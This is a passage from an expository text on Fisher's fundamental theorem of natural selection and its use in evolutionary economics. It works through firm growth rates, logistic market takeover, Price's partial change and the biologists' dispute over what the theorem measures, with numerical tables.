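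They also generalize the formula to give growth in a future year without calculating the years in between. The industry's growth factor in the year that begins ten years from now is the mean of R¹¹ divided by the mean of R¹⁰, both weighted by today's shares. For the three firms this is 2.842/2.516 = 1.129, so the industry will be growing at 12.9 percent a year by then.

Calculating over whole periods also affects the change in variance. Over the first year, the variance of cost rises by 2.25 instead of 2.76. Part of the difference comes from dividing by 1.07. The rest comes from subtracting the square of the fall in mean cost, which is 0.57², or about 0.33. This subtraction is also why the variance in Andersen and Holm's simulation falls from the first round, even though the starting distribution is symmetric.

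These differences are small because the firms' growth factors are close to one. If half of an industry's output instead came from firms that double every year and half from firms that don't grow, the mean growth factor would be 1.5 and the variance 0.25. The mean would then rise by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.167, over the year. Using the variance alone would overstate the increase by half.

A growth factor of zero can also represent a closure, for which the continuous rate would be minus infinity. If firms with a tenth of output close and all the others grow by 10 percent, mean R is 0.99 and Var(R) is 0.1089. The formula gives a rise in mean R of 0.11, to 1.10, which is the survivors' growth factor.

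Ahmed and colleagues tested the continuous and whole-generation versions on a simulated population based on the influenza virus, in which harmful mutations are common and have large effects. When selection and mutation balance, the continuous equations imply that the variance of growth rates equals the average loss from mutation, which was 0.070 per generation, but the simulated variance settled at 0.096. The whole-generation version predicted a variance of 0.0351 for R, which matched the simulation. When Ahmed and colleagues split each generation into ten smaller steps, the variance of growth rates fell to 0.073, close to the continuous prediction. The error therefore comes from large changes within a single step. The continuous equations are accurate enough for firms that grow by a few percent between one set of accounts and the next.

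### Two kinds of firm

The course of selection is easy to follow when an industry has only two kinds of firm. Firms of the fitter kind all grow at one rate, and the others all grow at a lower rate. The fitness gap, d, is the difference between the two rates, and x is the combined market share of the fitter firms.

The mean growth rate is the slower rate plus xd. The fast firms are therefore (1 − x)d above the mean and the slow ones are xd below it, which gives a variance of

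x × (1 − x)²d² + (1 − x) × x²d² = x(1 − x)d².

This is also the rate at which mean growth rises. The factor x(1 − x) is about 0.01 when the fitter firms have 1 percent of the market, 0.09 when they have 10 percent and 0.25 when they have half. Beyond half, it falls symmetrically. If the gap stays constant, the industry improves fastest when the two kinds of firm each have half the market, about 25 times as fast as when the fitter firms had 1 percent.

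To find how long this takes, divide the output of the fast firms by the output of the slow ones. The result is x/(1 − x), and it grows at rate d, since its top grows faster than its bottom by exactly that much. Sigmund lists this as the quotient rule. It applies to any two types in a population, however many others there are. Starting from a share of x₀,

x/(1 − x) = x₀/(1 − x₀) × exp(dt).

Solving for x gives the logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. The share grows almost exponentially while it is small, rises most steeply at 50 percent and levels off as it approaches 100 percent.

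When the fast firms hold 1 percent of the market, the slow firms produce 99 times as much. The fast firms need a time of ln(99)/d, or about 4.6/d, to close that gap and reach half the market.

| Fitness gap (d) | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 1% to 50% | Fastest rise in mean growth rate, in percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 48 | 44 | 92 | 0.06 |
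| 20% a year | 12 | 11 | 23 | 1 |
| 100% a year | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 25 |

Going from half the market to 99 percent takes another 4.6/d. Starting with a smaller share adds relatively little time, because the time to reach 50 percent depends on the logarithm of the starting share. Fast firms that begin with a thousandth of the market instead of a hundredth take about 1.5 times as long to get there.

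When fitter firms grow from 1 percent of the market to half of it, more than half of that time passes before they reach 10 percent, and average cost hardly changes during that period. Suppose new firms have a unit cost of 80 dollars and old firms 100, with a selection intensity of 0.01, so that the new firms' growth rate is 20 percentage points a year higher. When the new firms have 1 percent of the market, mean cost is 99.80 dollars and falls by 4 cents a year. Twelve years later, they have 10 percent, and mean cost is 98 dollars and falls by 36 cents a year. At 23 years from the start, they have half the market, and mean cost is 90 dollars and falls by a dollar a year.

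The times in the table assume continuous growth, so a gap of 100 percent a year multiplies the ratio of fast firms' output to slow firms' output by about 2.7 each year. If the fast firms instead double their output each year while the slow ones don't grow, the ratio only doubles, and the fast firms take 6.6 years to reach half the market instead of 4.6. With a gap of 20 percent, they take 25 years instead of 23, a much smaller proportional difference.

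### Why doubling the gap only halves the takeover time

Doubling the gap d makes the mean growth rate rise four times as fast at any given share, because its rate of increase, x(1 − x)d², depends on the square of d. The takeover time, 4.6/d, only halves. If one industry's mean growth rate rises four times as fast as another's at the same market shares, its takeover should therefore take half as long.

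The two results fit together because a larger gap also means there is more to gain. Over a complete takeover, the industry's mean growth rate rises by d, from the slow rate to the fast one. If d doubles, the mean rises twice as far in half the time, which is four times as much per year. The same follows from the result in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that the variance of growth rates is the square of the speed at which market shares move. The distance from a 1 percent share to a 50 percent share is the same whatever the gap, so doubling the speed halves the time, and it quadruples the rate at which the mean improves because that rate is the square of the speed.

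When the gap in growth rates between new and old firms doubles, the takeover time halves, but the effect on mean unit cost depends on why the gap doubled. If the new firms' cost advantage doubles from 20 to 40 dollars, mean cost falls four times as fast. If the advantage stays at 20 dollars but selection becomes twice as intense, mean cost falls only twice as fast, because each unit of output that moves to the new firms saves the same amount as before.

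### When the gap changes, or chance intervenes

A logistic curve appears only if the gap between rivals stays constant. In an essay on Edwin Mansfield, a pioneer in the study of how innovations spread, Metcalfe distinguishes the logistic law from the logistic curve. The law describes how rival technologies gain and lose ground against one another, and the curve is the special case in which the law's parameters are fixed. Metcalfe cites Geroski's finding that many real diffusion curves start to flatten before the innovation reaches half its final level. One reason may be that the makers of new equipment cannot expand fast enough to meet demand. The old technology may also improve once it has a rival, which historians of technology call the sailing ship effect.

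When the gap in growth rates between fast and slow firms changes over time, the ratio of their market shares still grows at whatever the gap is at the time. Fast firms that start with 1 percent of the market therefore reach half of it when the yearly gaps add up to 4.6. With a constant gap of 40 percent a year, this takes just under 12 years. If the gap starts at 40 percent but shrinks continuously at 10 percent a year as the slow firms catch up, the gaps add up to only 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the fast firms never reach half. Their share levels off at about 36 percent as the two kinds of firm become equally fit.

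Mansfield's data on 12 innovations in four industries show how quickly firms can catch up. It took 5 to 10 years on average, and often longer, for half the firms to begin using an important innovation. To grow from 1 percent of output to half in that time purely by outgrowing the others, the first users would need a fitness gap of 46 to 92 percent a year. The comparison is rough, because Mansfield counted the firms that had adopted an innovation, not their share of output. But a firm can adopt a method much sooner than a rival could grow large enough to replace it, and each adoption narrows the fitness gap.

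The equations also leave out luck. *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* compares a model in which the fitter of two types is certain to take over, on a time scale of 1/d, with one in which chance affects who reproduces, so either type can take over. The fitter type is most likely to be lost while it is rare. If a new kind of firm has 1 percent of the market and consists of a single company, one lost lawsuit or failed loan can eliminate it. The new kind would be much safer if twenty small companies held that share.

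## What Fisher's theorem says in biology, and the dispute over it

The growth model for firms assumes that each firm keeps its unit cost from one year to the next. Organisms that reproduce sexually do not pass on their fitness so simply. A seedling gets half of each parent's genes in a new combination, and a gene that helped the parent may help the seedling less. Fisher intended his theorem to cover such organisms, which is much of the reason it is hard to understand.

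In 1930, Fisher equated the "rate of increase in fitness of any organism at any time" with its genetic variance in fitness. He used "organism" to mean a population or species, and "genetic variance" to mean what biologists now call additive genetic variance. Biologists took four decades to work out what he meant by the rate of increase in fitness, and they still disagree about how much the answer matters.

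### Average effects and additive genetic variance

Suppose one gene in a field of plants comes in two versions, A1 and A2. Every plant carries two copies, so there are three types of plant. The shares and fitnesses in this example come from Ewens and Lessard (2015), *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. Grafen (2018) reworked the example in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*.

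| Type of plant | Share of population | Copies of A1 | Fitness (offspring per plant) | Fitness on the best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1A1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.171 |
| A1A2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.029 |
| A2A2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.886 |
| Mean | | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first copy of A1 adds 0.1 to a plant's fitness and the second adds 0.2. Fisher summarized both with a single number, the average effect. It is the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the number of copies, with each type of plant weighted by its share of the population. The slope equals the covariance of copies and fitness divided by the variance of copies, which is 0.08/0.56 = 0.143. Replacing an A2 with an A1 therefore raises fitness by 0.143 on average in this population. With a different mix of plants, the slope could be anything from 0.1 to 0.2.

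The additive genetic variance is the variance of the fitnesses on the line:

0.2 × 0.171² + 0.4 × 0.029² + 0.4 × 0.114² = 0.0114.

The full variance in fitness is slightly larger, 0.0120, because the plants do not lie exactly on the line. With many genes, a plant's predicted fitness is the sum of the average effects of the genes it carries, and the additive genetic variance is the variance of those sums.

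Plants with more copies of A1 leave more offspring, so A1 rises from 40 to 44 percent of all copies in the next generation. The average plant then carries 0.88 copies instead of 0.8. At 0.143 per copy, the extra 0.08 copies contribute 0.0114, which is exactly the additive genetic variance. For whole generations, the variance must also be divided by mean fitness, as with the growth factors of firms, but here the mean is 1.

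Sickle-cell anaemia illustrates why Fisher did not use the full variance. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, while people with two copies have the disease. Suppose, for simplicity, that people with one copy have a fitness of 1, everyone else has 0.8, and both versions of the gene are equally common. If people mate at random, half of them have one copy. Mean fitness is 0.9 and its variance is 0.01, but the best-fitting line is flat because the first copy raises fitness by 0.2 and the second lowers it by 0.2, so the additive genetic variance is zero. People with one copy leave more children, but many of those children have two copies or none, and mean fitness stays at 0.9.

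### The belief that mean fitness always rises

For decades most biologists took Fisher's sentence to be about the total rate of change in mean fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so on that reading natural selection can never lower a population's mean fitness. This fit the picture the geneticist Sewall Wright had introduced in 1932, in which a population climbs towards the nearest peak in a landscape where height represents mean fitness. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch, 2015) reports that Wright and others thought Fisher's result supported this picture, and that Fisher strongly objected.

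The plant example already contradicts the total reading. If the plants mate at random, mean fitness rises by 0.0074 to 1.0074 in the next generation, not by the 0.0114 that the total reading implies. The original population had more A1A1 and A2A2 plants than random mating produces, so mating replaces some of them with A1A2 plants, whose fitness of 1.0 is below 1.05, the midpoint of the other two types' fitnesses.

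The total change equals the additive genetic variance only under narrow conditions. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, lists random mating, no dominance and no epistasis. Dominance means that the effect of one copy of a gene depends on the other copy, as it does in the plants. Epistasis means that the effect depends on other genes. A weaker claim is that mean fitness always rises, even if not by exactly the variance. Birch confirms this for models with one gene, random mating, constant fitnesses and selection that acts only through survival.

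With two genes, even this weaker claim fails. Suppose an organism carries one copy of each gene, and the combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1.2, while Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.8. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1.2 and no variance in fitness. If its members mate at random and their genes recombine freely, a quarter of the offspring are Ab or aB, and mean fitness falls to 1.1. Biologists usually cite a two-gene model that Moran published in 1964, in which mean fitness declines over time and the population settles far from any peak.

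Mean fitness can also fall when the fitness of a type depends on how common each type is. A gene spreads if its carriers do better than their rivals, even if its spread makes everyone worse off. Sacks showed in 1967 that such selection can hold a population at a stable point where mean fitness is at a minimum.

These models refuted the usual reading of the theorem, but probably not Fisher's own. Birch notes that Fisher himself had constructed a case in which an evolving population's mean fitness declines, in a 1941 paper. According to *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank 2026), Fisher insisted that same year that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness. Yet by 1970, according to Frank's earlier article, every author except A. W. F. Edwards had given up on the theorem in the general form Fisher claimed for it.

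### Price's reconstruction

In a 1972 article, George Price worked out what Fisher had meant. He argued that Fisher was describing only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from natural selection.

Price writes mean fitness as a sum of average effects times gene frequencies:

M = sum of bQ.

Here Q is the frequency of one version of a gene, and b is its average effect, scaled so that the products add up to mean fitness. Both b and Q can change from one moment to the next. If primes mark the later values, the total change in M is the sum of two parts:

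partial change = sum of b × (Q′ − Q)

environmental change = sum of (b′ − b) × Q′.

The partial change is the change in mean fitness that would occur if gene frequencies changed as they actually do but each gene kept its original average effect. The environmental change is the rest of the change in mean fitness. Fisher's theorem is that the partial change, per unit of time, equals the additive genetic variance in fitness.

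In the field of plants, b is 1.1714 for A1 and 0.8857 for A2. As A1 rises from 40 to 44 percent, the partial change is

0.04 × 1.1714 − 0.04 × 0.8857 = 0.0114.

After a round of random mating, the best-fitting line has moved, and b is 1.1686 for A1 and 0.8806 for A2. The environmental change is therefore

0.44 × (−0.0028) + 0.56 × (−0.0051) = −0.0041.

The two parts add up to the total of about 0.0074. However, nothing outside the plants has changed, and each type of plant has the same fitness as before. Fisher used "environment" in an unusually wide sense that includes the other genes in the population, so he counted the effects of dominance and epistasis as environmental, along with those of climate, crowding and competing species.

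The best evidence for Price's reading comes from the sentence just before Fisher's statement of the theorem, where Fisher attributes the increase in fitness to "all changes in gene ratio". Elsewhere Fisher writes of the increase "produced by Natural Selection", although he often leaves those words out. He also had a separate equation for the total change:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C.

W is the additive genetic variance, D is the rate at which a deteriorating environment lowers fitness, and M/C is the effect of crowding, where M is mean fitness and C is a constant. If selection adds 2 percentage points to a species' growth rate each year, deterioration subtracts 1.8 and C is 5 years, mean fitness settles at 5 × (0.02 − 0.018) = 0.01, or growth of 1 percent a year. Crowding then subtracts the remaining 0.2 points each year, so mean fitness stops changing even though selection still adds 2 points.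 Fisher expected something like this in nature, because a species whose mean growth rate stayed far from zero would either die out or overrun the earth.

Price blames the long confusion mainly on Fisher's writing. Fisher had no symbol for the partial change, so he had to express it in words. Price calls Fisher's definition of the average effect in the 1930 book the most confusing published scientific writing he knows. The 1958 edition added to the confusion by printing an old version of the derivation followed by its replacement, probably because the publisher had not understood that the old one was meant to be removed.

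### An example in which selection lowers mean fitness

Suppose a population consists of cooperators, whose share is c, and defectors. Cooperators produce something that benefits everyone, but producing it lowers their own fitness, meaning their growth rate, by 1. The fitness of cooperators is 3c and that of defectors is 3c + 1. Each type breeds true, so the additive genetic variance in fitness equals the total variance in fitness.

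Defectors always grow faster by 1, whatever the value of c. From the formula for two types of firm, the variance is c(1 − c), and the cooperators' share falls at the same rate. Mean fitness is

c × 3c + (1 − c) × (3c + 1) = 1 + 2c.

When c = 0.5, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors 2.5, so the mean is 2. The share of cooperators is falling at 0.25. With each type's fitness held fixed, this shift towards the fitter type raises mean fitness at

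0.25 × (2.5 − 1.5) = +0.25.

This is the partial change, and it equals the variance. But the loss of cooperators also lowers every type's fitness, because each contains the term 3c, which falls at a rate of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. This is the environmental change. Mean fitness therefore falls at a rate of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

| Share of cooperators (c) | Mean fitness | Partial change | Environmental change | Total change |
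|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | +0.09 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | +0.09 | −0.27 | −0.18 |

The defectors' share follows the logistic curve of the previous section because their advantage over cooperators is constant. An observer who saw only the shares and the variance could not tell this population from one whose mean fitness was rising. As defectors take over the whole population, the partial changes add up to +1 and the environmental changes to −3, so mean fitness falls from 3 to 1.

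This case fits well with Price's account of the theorem, in which selection always improves a species' fitness "to live under the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Under the conditions at c = 0.5, a defector has a fitness of 2.5. Once the whole population defects, those conditions are gone and a defector's fitness is 1.

### Whether the partial change measures natural selection

Price thought he had rescued Fisher's mathematics, but the result disappointed him. He considered it a defect that Fisher treated interactions between genes as part of the environment. He saw a much more serious defect in the shifting standard of fitness, which means selection can improve fitness at every moment without raising it in the long run. He hoped someone would find a deeper definition of fitness, based on a fixed standard, and explain why and when fitness in that sense increases.

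Warren Ewens, a mathematical population geneticist, brought Price's reading to his field's attention in 1989 and named the partial change. He agreed with Price that the theorem was correct but of little practical use. In their 2015 article, Ewens and Sabin Lessard consider two interpretations of the partial change, both of which Fisher used: as the change due to gene frequencies, and as the change due to natural selection. They are unhappy with both and also see little long-term relevance in the theorem.

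Birch explains that the interpretation in terms of natural selection works only if selection has no effect on the part of the total that Fisher left out. But the average effect of a gene often depends on gene frequencies, so selection changes the average effects when it changes the frequencies. The cooperators are an extreme case, since their whole environmental change results from the spread of defectors, which spread only because of selection. If everything selection causes counts as its contribution, that contribution at c = 0.5 is −0.5, not +0.25.

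In 2008, the philosopher Samir Okasha proposed interpreting the partial change as the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that when fitness depends on the mix of genes, selection cannot act without changing the environment, in Fisher's broad sense of the word. The claim that selection raises mean fitness in a constant environment then applies only to cases where biologists already knew that mean fitness rises.

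Grafen defends Fisher's interpretation. His first argument concerns the reshuffling of genes, which the field of plants illustrates. Selection in the first generation is the same however the plants reproduce, because the number of offspring each type has doesn't depend on the method of reproduction. But the total change in mean fitness varies widely with the method. The last column of the table covers a case in which the figures 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 are the plants' heights in metres and all plants have the same fitness, so there is no selection.

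| How the plants reproduce | Total change in mean fitness | Partial change | Remainder | Change in mean height without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By cloning | +0.0120 | +0.0114 | +0.0006 | 0 |
| By random mating | +0.0074 | +0.0114 | −0.0041 | −0.0040 |
| By self-fertilization | +0.0220 | +0.0114 | +0.0106 | +0.0100 |

Mean height changes under both sexual systems even though no plant has an advantage. The remainder for fitness is nearly the same size, so Grafen concludes that it comes from the mating system and that a measure of selection should exclude it. Fisher imagined a plant that crosses with others in years when a pollinator is present and fertilizes itself in other years. Its mean fitness would rise and fall with the presence of the pollinator, without the species becoming better or worse adapted.

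The test with heights cannot settle the case of the cooperators, because both the partial change and the environmental change would be zero without selection. If cooperating did not lower an organism's own fitness, both types would have the same fitness, so their shares and everyone's fitness would stay constant. To exclude the environmental change, Grafen needs his second argument, that natural selection has no foresight. Selection sorts organisms by their current fitness, and any effect of the new mix on later fitness comes after the sorting.

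Grafen applies this reasoning to the hawk–dove game, a standard model of animal conflict in which hawks fight over a resource and doves share it or retreat. In his example, doves in an all-dove population average 6.25 offspring each, but hawks spread until they make up half the population, and the average falls to 5.625. Most biologists would call the spread of hawks natural selection, and the positive partial change reflects the hawks' advantage at each step. Birch can accept this and still count the lower average as an effect of selection. The disagreement is therefore about which consequences to attribute to selection, and calculation cannot settle it.

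Ewens and Lessard (2019) replied to Grafen in *The left-hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, and Grafen reports that they remained unconvinced. In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Grafen (2020) complains that opponents of Fisher's measure of selection have not proposed one of their own. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to separate selection from the rest of evolution, but it has less force against someone who wants to predict mean fitness, which depends on the total change.

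The two sides are closer on what the partial change measures. Birch cites a suggestion by Ewens that it is the part of the total change that does not depend on who mates with whom. In 2025 Lessard developed a similar idea by comparing clonal and sexual reproduction in a population with one gene that has any number of versions, and found that the partial change is the change that stays the same however the genes are reshuffled. In the table it is 0.0114 in every row. This finding gives the partial change a clear meaning without any claim about what caused it. Lessard shows that the result also holds for the mean of any other characteristic, such as height, if the additive genetic covariance of that characteristic with fitness replaces the additive genetic variance.

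### Exactness, usefulness and maximization

Grafen and others also reject Price's hope for a fixed standard of fitness. Grafen thinks none exists, because a new competitor or strain of disease changes what counts as good design. Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, compares selection to generals who always prepare for the last war. Their preparations are never ideal for the next one, but military technology still improves.

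Queller's main example is the sex ratio. When females are in excess, mothers who produce more sons have more grandchildren, and the theorem includes this advantage. As sons become more common, they face more competition, which reduces the total gain in fitness. Queller admits it is "a bit of a cheat" to leave out this later effect, since selection caused it too. He defends the omission because knock-on effects vary from case to case and can raise or lower fitness, while the direct effect of sorting always raises it.

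Queller derives the theorem from Price's 1970 equation for the change in the average of any characteristic. He takes fitness as the characteristic, counts only the part that parents pass on to their offspring, and drops the term for changes between parents and offspring. The remaining term is the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. Queller would rename the result "the fundamental theorem of adaptation". He notes that the breeder's equation, which farmers' advisers and geneticists use to predict the results of selective breeding, drops the same term. He suspects that critics have treated the breeder's equation more kindly because they judge it as a practical approximation.

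Whether the theorem is exact depends on how one reads Fisher's words. Crow (2002), in *Here's to Fisher, Additive Genetic Variance, and the Fundamental Theorem*, wrote that Fisher's statement is "not exact, and therefore not a theorem", although he admired how much evolutionary meaning it contains. Plutynski (2006), in *What was Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection and what was it for?*, defends it as a true theorem if its terms are used strictly as Fisher defined them. The two judgements are compatible because Fisher's 1930 sentence is right only if "rate of increase in fitness" means the partial change rather than what the phrase ordinarily means.

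In a 2024 article, Ewens called the theorem "certainly the most controversial" part of the theory that predicts how populations will evolve. According to *A Historical Study on Ronald Aylmer Fisher's "Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection"*, he reversed his earlier support for the theorem in that article and argued that it is flawed and should disappear from the scientific literature. Birch, also a critic, considers the theorem mathematically sound when stated carefully.

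Birch objects that some biologists use the theorem to support a stronger idea, that natural selection maximizes fitness. *The purpose of adaptation* (2017), for example, treats it as a formal foundation for the view that organisms will appear to be trying to maximize their fitness. Birch separates two claims about mean fitness. The first is that populations come to rest only where mean fitness is at a maximum. The theorem cannot establish this, because the total change determines where a population comes to rest. The second is that selection always pushes mean fitness upwards, even if something else pushes it down. This would follow only if the partial change were the whole effect of selection, which Birch denies. He recommends looking for conditions under which selection does maximize fitness, then checking whether a particular characteristic evolved under them.

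Grafen makes a more modest claim for the theorem. He defends the idea that selection improves fitness, but not the separate idea that organisms behave as if they were maximizing it. He sees much of the theorem's value in the definition of fitness that makes it true. When individuals differ in age, it is not obvious how to weigh an animal's chance of survival against the number of its young. Fisher's definition settles this by weighting each age group according to its expected contribution to future generations.

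Grafen, the theorem's leading defender, also accepts in a 2020 article that it leaves out one effect of selection. He models a population in which the best value of a characteristic, such as height, moves steadily as the environment changes, and the population's average lags behind it. Once the gap is steady, the additive genetic variance and the deterioration of the environment cancel out exactly, much as Fisher had supposed. But the model also has a term missing from Fisher's equation. If the average height is already ideal, tall and short individuals still do worse than the rest, so selection narrows the spread of heights and mean fitness rises. The additive genetic variance in fitness is zero in this case, because being taller is no better on average than being shorter. Grafen concludes that the theorem covers only selection that moves a characteristic in some direction, so Fisher was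 not quite right to identify the additive genetic variance with the effect of natural selection.

### The theorem as a case of the chain rule

Frank's 2026 article shows that the split between partial and environmental change is a piece of ordinary algebra. When two numbers b and x are multiplied together and both change, the change in their product is

b × (change in x) + x′ × (change in b),

where x′ is the new value of x. This is the chain rule of calculus, applied to a product and to changes of any size. If a shop sells 10 lamps at 5 dollars one day and 12 lamps at 4 dollars the next, its revenue falls by 2 dollars. The two extra lamps add 10 dollars at the old price, and the price cut takes away 12 dollars on the new quantity. Fisher's theorem has the same form, with average effects in place of prices and gene frequencies in place of quantities. The theorem also requires one further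 step, to show that the first term equals the additive genetic variance.

Over a whole period, the split depends on which price stays fixed. At the new price, the extra lamps add only 8 dollars and the price cut on the original 10 lamps takes away 10 dollars, but the total is the same. The difference between the two versions disappears when the changes are very small, which is one reason the theorem is simplest in continuous time.

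Economists use the same algebra to study why one group earns more than another. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition splits the gap into a part that comes from differences in characteristics such as education and a part that comes from differences in what the labour market pays for those characteristics. Demographers split differences in death rates in a similar way. In each case the algebra is only a description, and it becomes a claim about causes when someone assumes that one factor could have changed while the other stayed fixed.

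Fisher made that decision for gene frequencies. In Frank's view, Fisher was asking what selection would have done to mean fitness if average effects had stayed the same, a kind of question that later became standard in the study of causes. Physicists similarly treat gravity as a separate force, although the path of a falling object also depends on friction. Many optimization methods, including those that train machine-learning models, use partial effects because the full effect of a change is too hard to calculate.

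Frank sees "no resolution" between biologists who find it misleading to separate selection from its consequences and those who find it useful, and he recommends understanding both views. The algebra supports him, since the cooperators' partial change of +0.25 and total change of −0.5 both follow from it. The partial change shows which type is spreading and how strongly selection favours it, while the total change shows whether the population will be better off.

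## Which reading of the theorem holds for an industry

If each firm's unit cost stays constant, the simplest reading of Fisher's theorem is correct for an industry's average cost. Selection lowers average cost at a rate of f × Var(h), and this is the total change, whatever happens to the price. For growth rates and profits, the variance gives only the partial change, and the total change can be zero.

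### Why firms rarely need the additive variance

Biologists separate additive from total variance because sexual reproduction breaks up the combinations of genes that selection has favoured. A growing firm keeps much the same factories, staff and contracts from year to year and doesn't mix its methods with a rival's, so the variance in Fisher's principle is the total variance among firms.

Holm and colleagues advise economists to be cautious with tools from biology, because many depend on how organisms pass on genes. Fisher's principle is one of the safer ones to borrow, since it requires only that firms keep their characteristics.

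Mergers come closest to sexual reproduction. Andersen and Holm suggest treating a merged firm as two parts, sized in proportion to the original firms. Suppose the 80-dollar firm in the three-firm example buys the 90-dollar firm, which has 30 percent of the market, and cuts the acquired firm's cost to 80 dollars. Mean cost falls by 0.3 × 10 = 3 dollars, nearly as much as in five years of selection. Under Andersen and Holm's method, the whole fall counts as change within firms.

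Something like the additive variance also appears when an economist predicts growth from cost alone. The slope f then resembles the average effect of a gene, and f² × Var(h) is the part of the variance in growth rates that cost predicts. In organisms, the unpredicted part is mostly lost when genes recombine. In an industry, it still raises mean growth if the reasons some firms grow quickly, apart from cost, persist.

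### When the price falls with average cost

The distinction between partial and total change matters as much for firms as for organisms. Metcalfe accounts for it with the phrase "in a constant environment" in his definition of the principle. The environment that affects a firm's growth rate includes the price of its product, which selection can change.

At a price of 100 dollars, the three firms with costs of 100, 90 and 80 dollars grow by 0, 10 and 20 percent a year, and the industry grows by 7 percent. If the price stayed at 100 dollars, mean growth would rise by 0.61 percentage points a year. But if customers wanted only 7 percent more each year, faster growth in output would leave goods unsold, and firms would cut the price until the industry's growth returned to 7 percent.

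Under the growth rule, the industry grows at f(price − mean h). With an f of 0.01, growth of 7 percent requires a price exactly 7 dollars above mean cost. Since mean cost falls at 61 cents a year, the price must do the same. This lowers every firm's growth rate by 0.01 × 0.61 = 0.0061 a year, while the shift of market share to faster-growing firms raises the mean by the same amount:

d(mean g)/dt = Var(g) + f × d(price)/dt = 0.0061 − 0.0061 = 0.

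The mean margin also stays constant, at 7 dollars a unit. Customers receive the whole saving through the lower price.

The market shares follow the same path as at a fixed price, because the falling price lowers all three growth rates equally.

| Year | Mean cost | Price | Growth of $100 firm | Growth of $90 firm | Growth of $80 firm | Industry growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $93.00 | $100.00 | 0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 7% |
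| 10 | $86.50 | $93.50 | −6.5% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 7% |
| 20 | $82.36 | $89.36 | −10.6% | −0.6% | 9.4% | 7% |
| 30 | $80.81 | $87.81 | −12.2% | −2.2% | 7.8% | 7% |

Every firm's growth slows throughout, but the industry's growth does not, because the firms that still grow fastest supply a rising share of the output. The 90-dollar firm starts with a margin of 10 dollars per unit and begins to lose money after about 18 years, although its cost never changes. Even the 80-dollar firm's margin falls, from 20 dollars towards 7, as it takes over the market.

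For mean cost, the environment that has to stay constant consists of the conditions that determine each firm's own cost, such as wages and the price of materials. The product's price is not part of it. If more expensive materials added 50 cents a year to every firm's unit cost, selection alone would still lower mean cost by 61 cents, but the net fall would be only 11 cents.

### Fisher's "deterioration of the environment"

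Fisher expected a similar balance in nature. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, describes it as an approximate conservation law, in which the "deterioration of the environment" usually takes away what selection adds to a population's mean fitness. Frank explains that this deterioration would most often come from competitors that are becoming better adapted. For the 90-dollar firm, the deterioration is the spread of the 80-dollar firm, which lowers the price.

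Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, asks why nobody believes that populations grew much more slowly in the Triassic, if selection has been improving fitness ever since. One of Kokko's examples is an environment that can support only two million individuals. Half belong to an ancestral type and half to an evolved type that multiplies 1.7 times as fast. After one round of competition, there are about 1.26 million of the evolved type and 0.74 million of the ancestral type. Once the ancestral type has disappeared, the evolved type is still fitter than its ancestor, but each individual leaves only one successor on average because it now competes only with its own type.

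Similarly, someone who studied the industry only after the 80-dollar firm had taken over would find a firm with a 7-dollar margin growing by 7 percent a year. The industry's average margin and growth rate were the same before selection began, so only the lower price and cost would show that anything had improved.

The balance is exact in this industry because demand grows at a fixed rate. In nature it is only approximate. Frank notes that Fisher applied it to all the species that might compete, since one species can expand at the expense of the rest. Similarly, an industry can outgrow the rest of the economy for a time if its lower prices attract customers from other products.

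Suppose an industry usually grows 7 percent a year, and customers buy about 1 percent more for each 1 percent fall in price. The falling price adds about 0.6 percentage points to growth at first, and less as the price settles. Once the price has fallen from 100 to 87 dollars, growth returns to 7 percent, but output remains about 15 percent higher than it would have been at the old price. In a passage that Frank quotes, Fisher similarly expected any excess of improvement over deterioration to result "principally in a steady increase in population", rather than a lasting rise in mean fitness.

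Selection causes the fall in price, so the biologists' dispute over what counts as an effect of selection applies here too. Fisher counted such consequences as environmental. On his reading, selection raises mean growth by 0.0061 a year and the falling price cancels the gain. A critic could reply that selection has no overall effect on mean growth. Both sides would predict the same prices, costs and profits. On either view, an investor would be wrong to take the variance of 0.0061 as a forecast of faster growth or wider margins.

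### Baez's theorem: change without improvement

The variance of growth rates also has a meaning that requires no constant environment. By John Baez's theorem in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, it equals the squared speed at which market shares move, even when each firm's growth depends on a price that the output of all the firms affects:

sum of (ds/dt)²/s = Var(g).

The proof starts from the replicator equation, ds/dt = s(g − mean g). Squaring ds/dt and dividing by s gives s(g − mean g)², and summing over all firms gives the variance of growth rates. The calculation uses only the growth rates at that moment, so the result holds even if those rates are about to change.

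For the three firms, the sum starts at 0.0061 whether the price is fixed or falling. At a fixed price, mean growth rises at this rate. When the price falls with mean cost, mean growth doesn't rise, but market shares still move at the same speed.

Dividing by s gives more weight to changes in the market shares of small firms. A gain of one percentage point a year adds 0.0005 to the sum if the firm has 20 percent of the market, but 0.01 if it has 1 percent, because the smaller firm is doubling its share.

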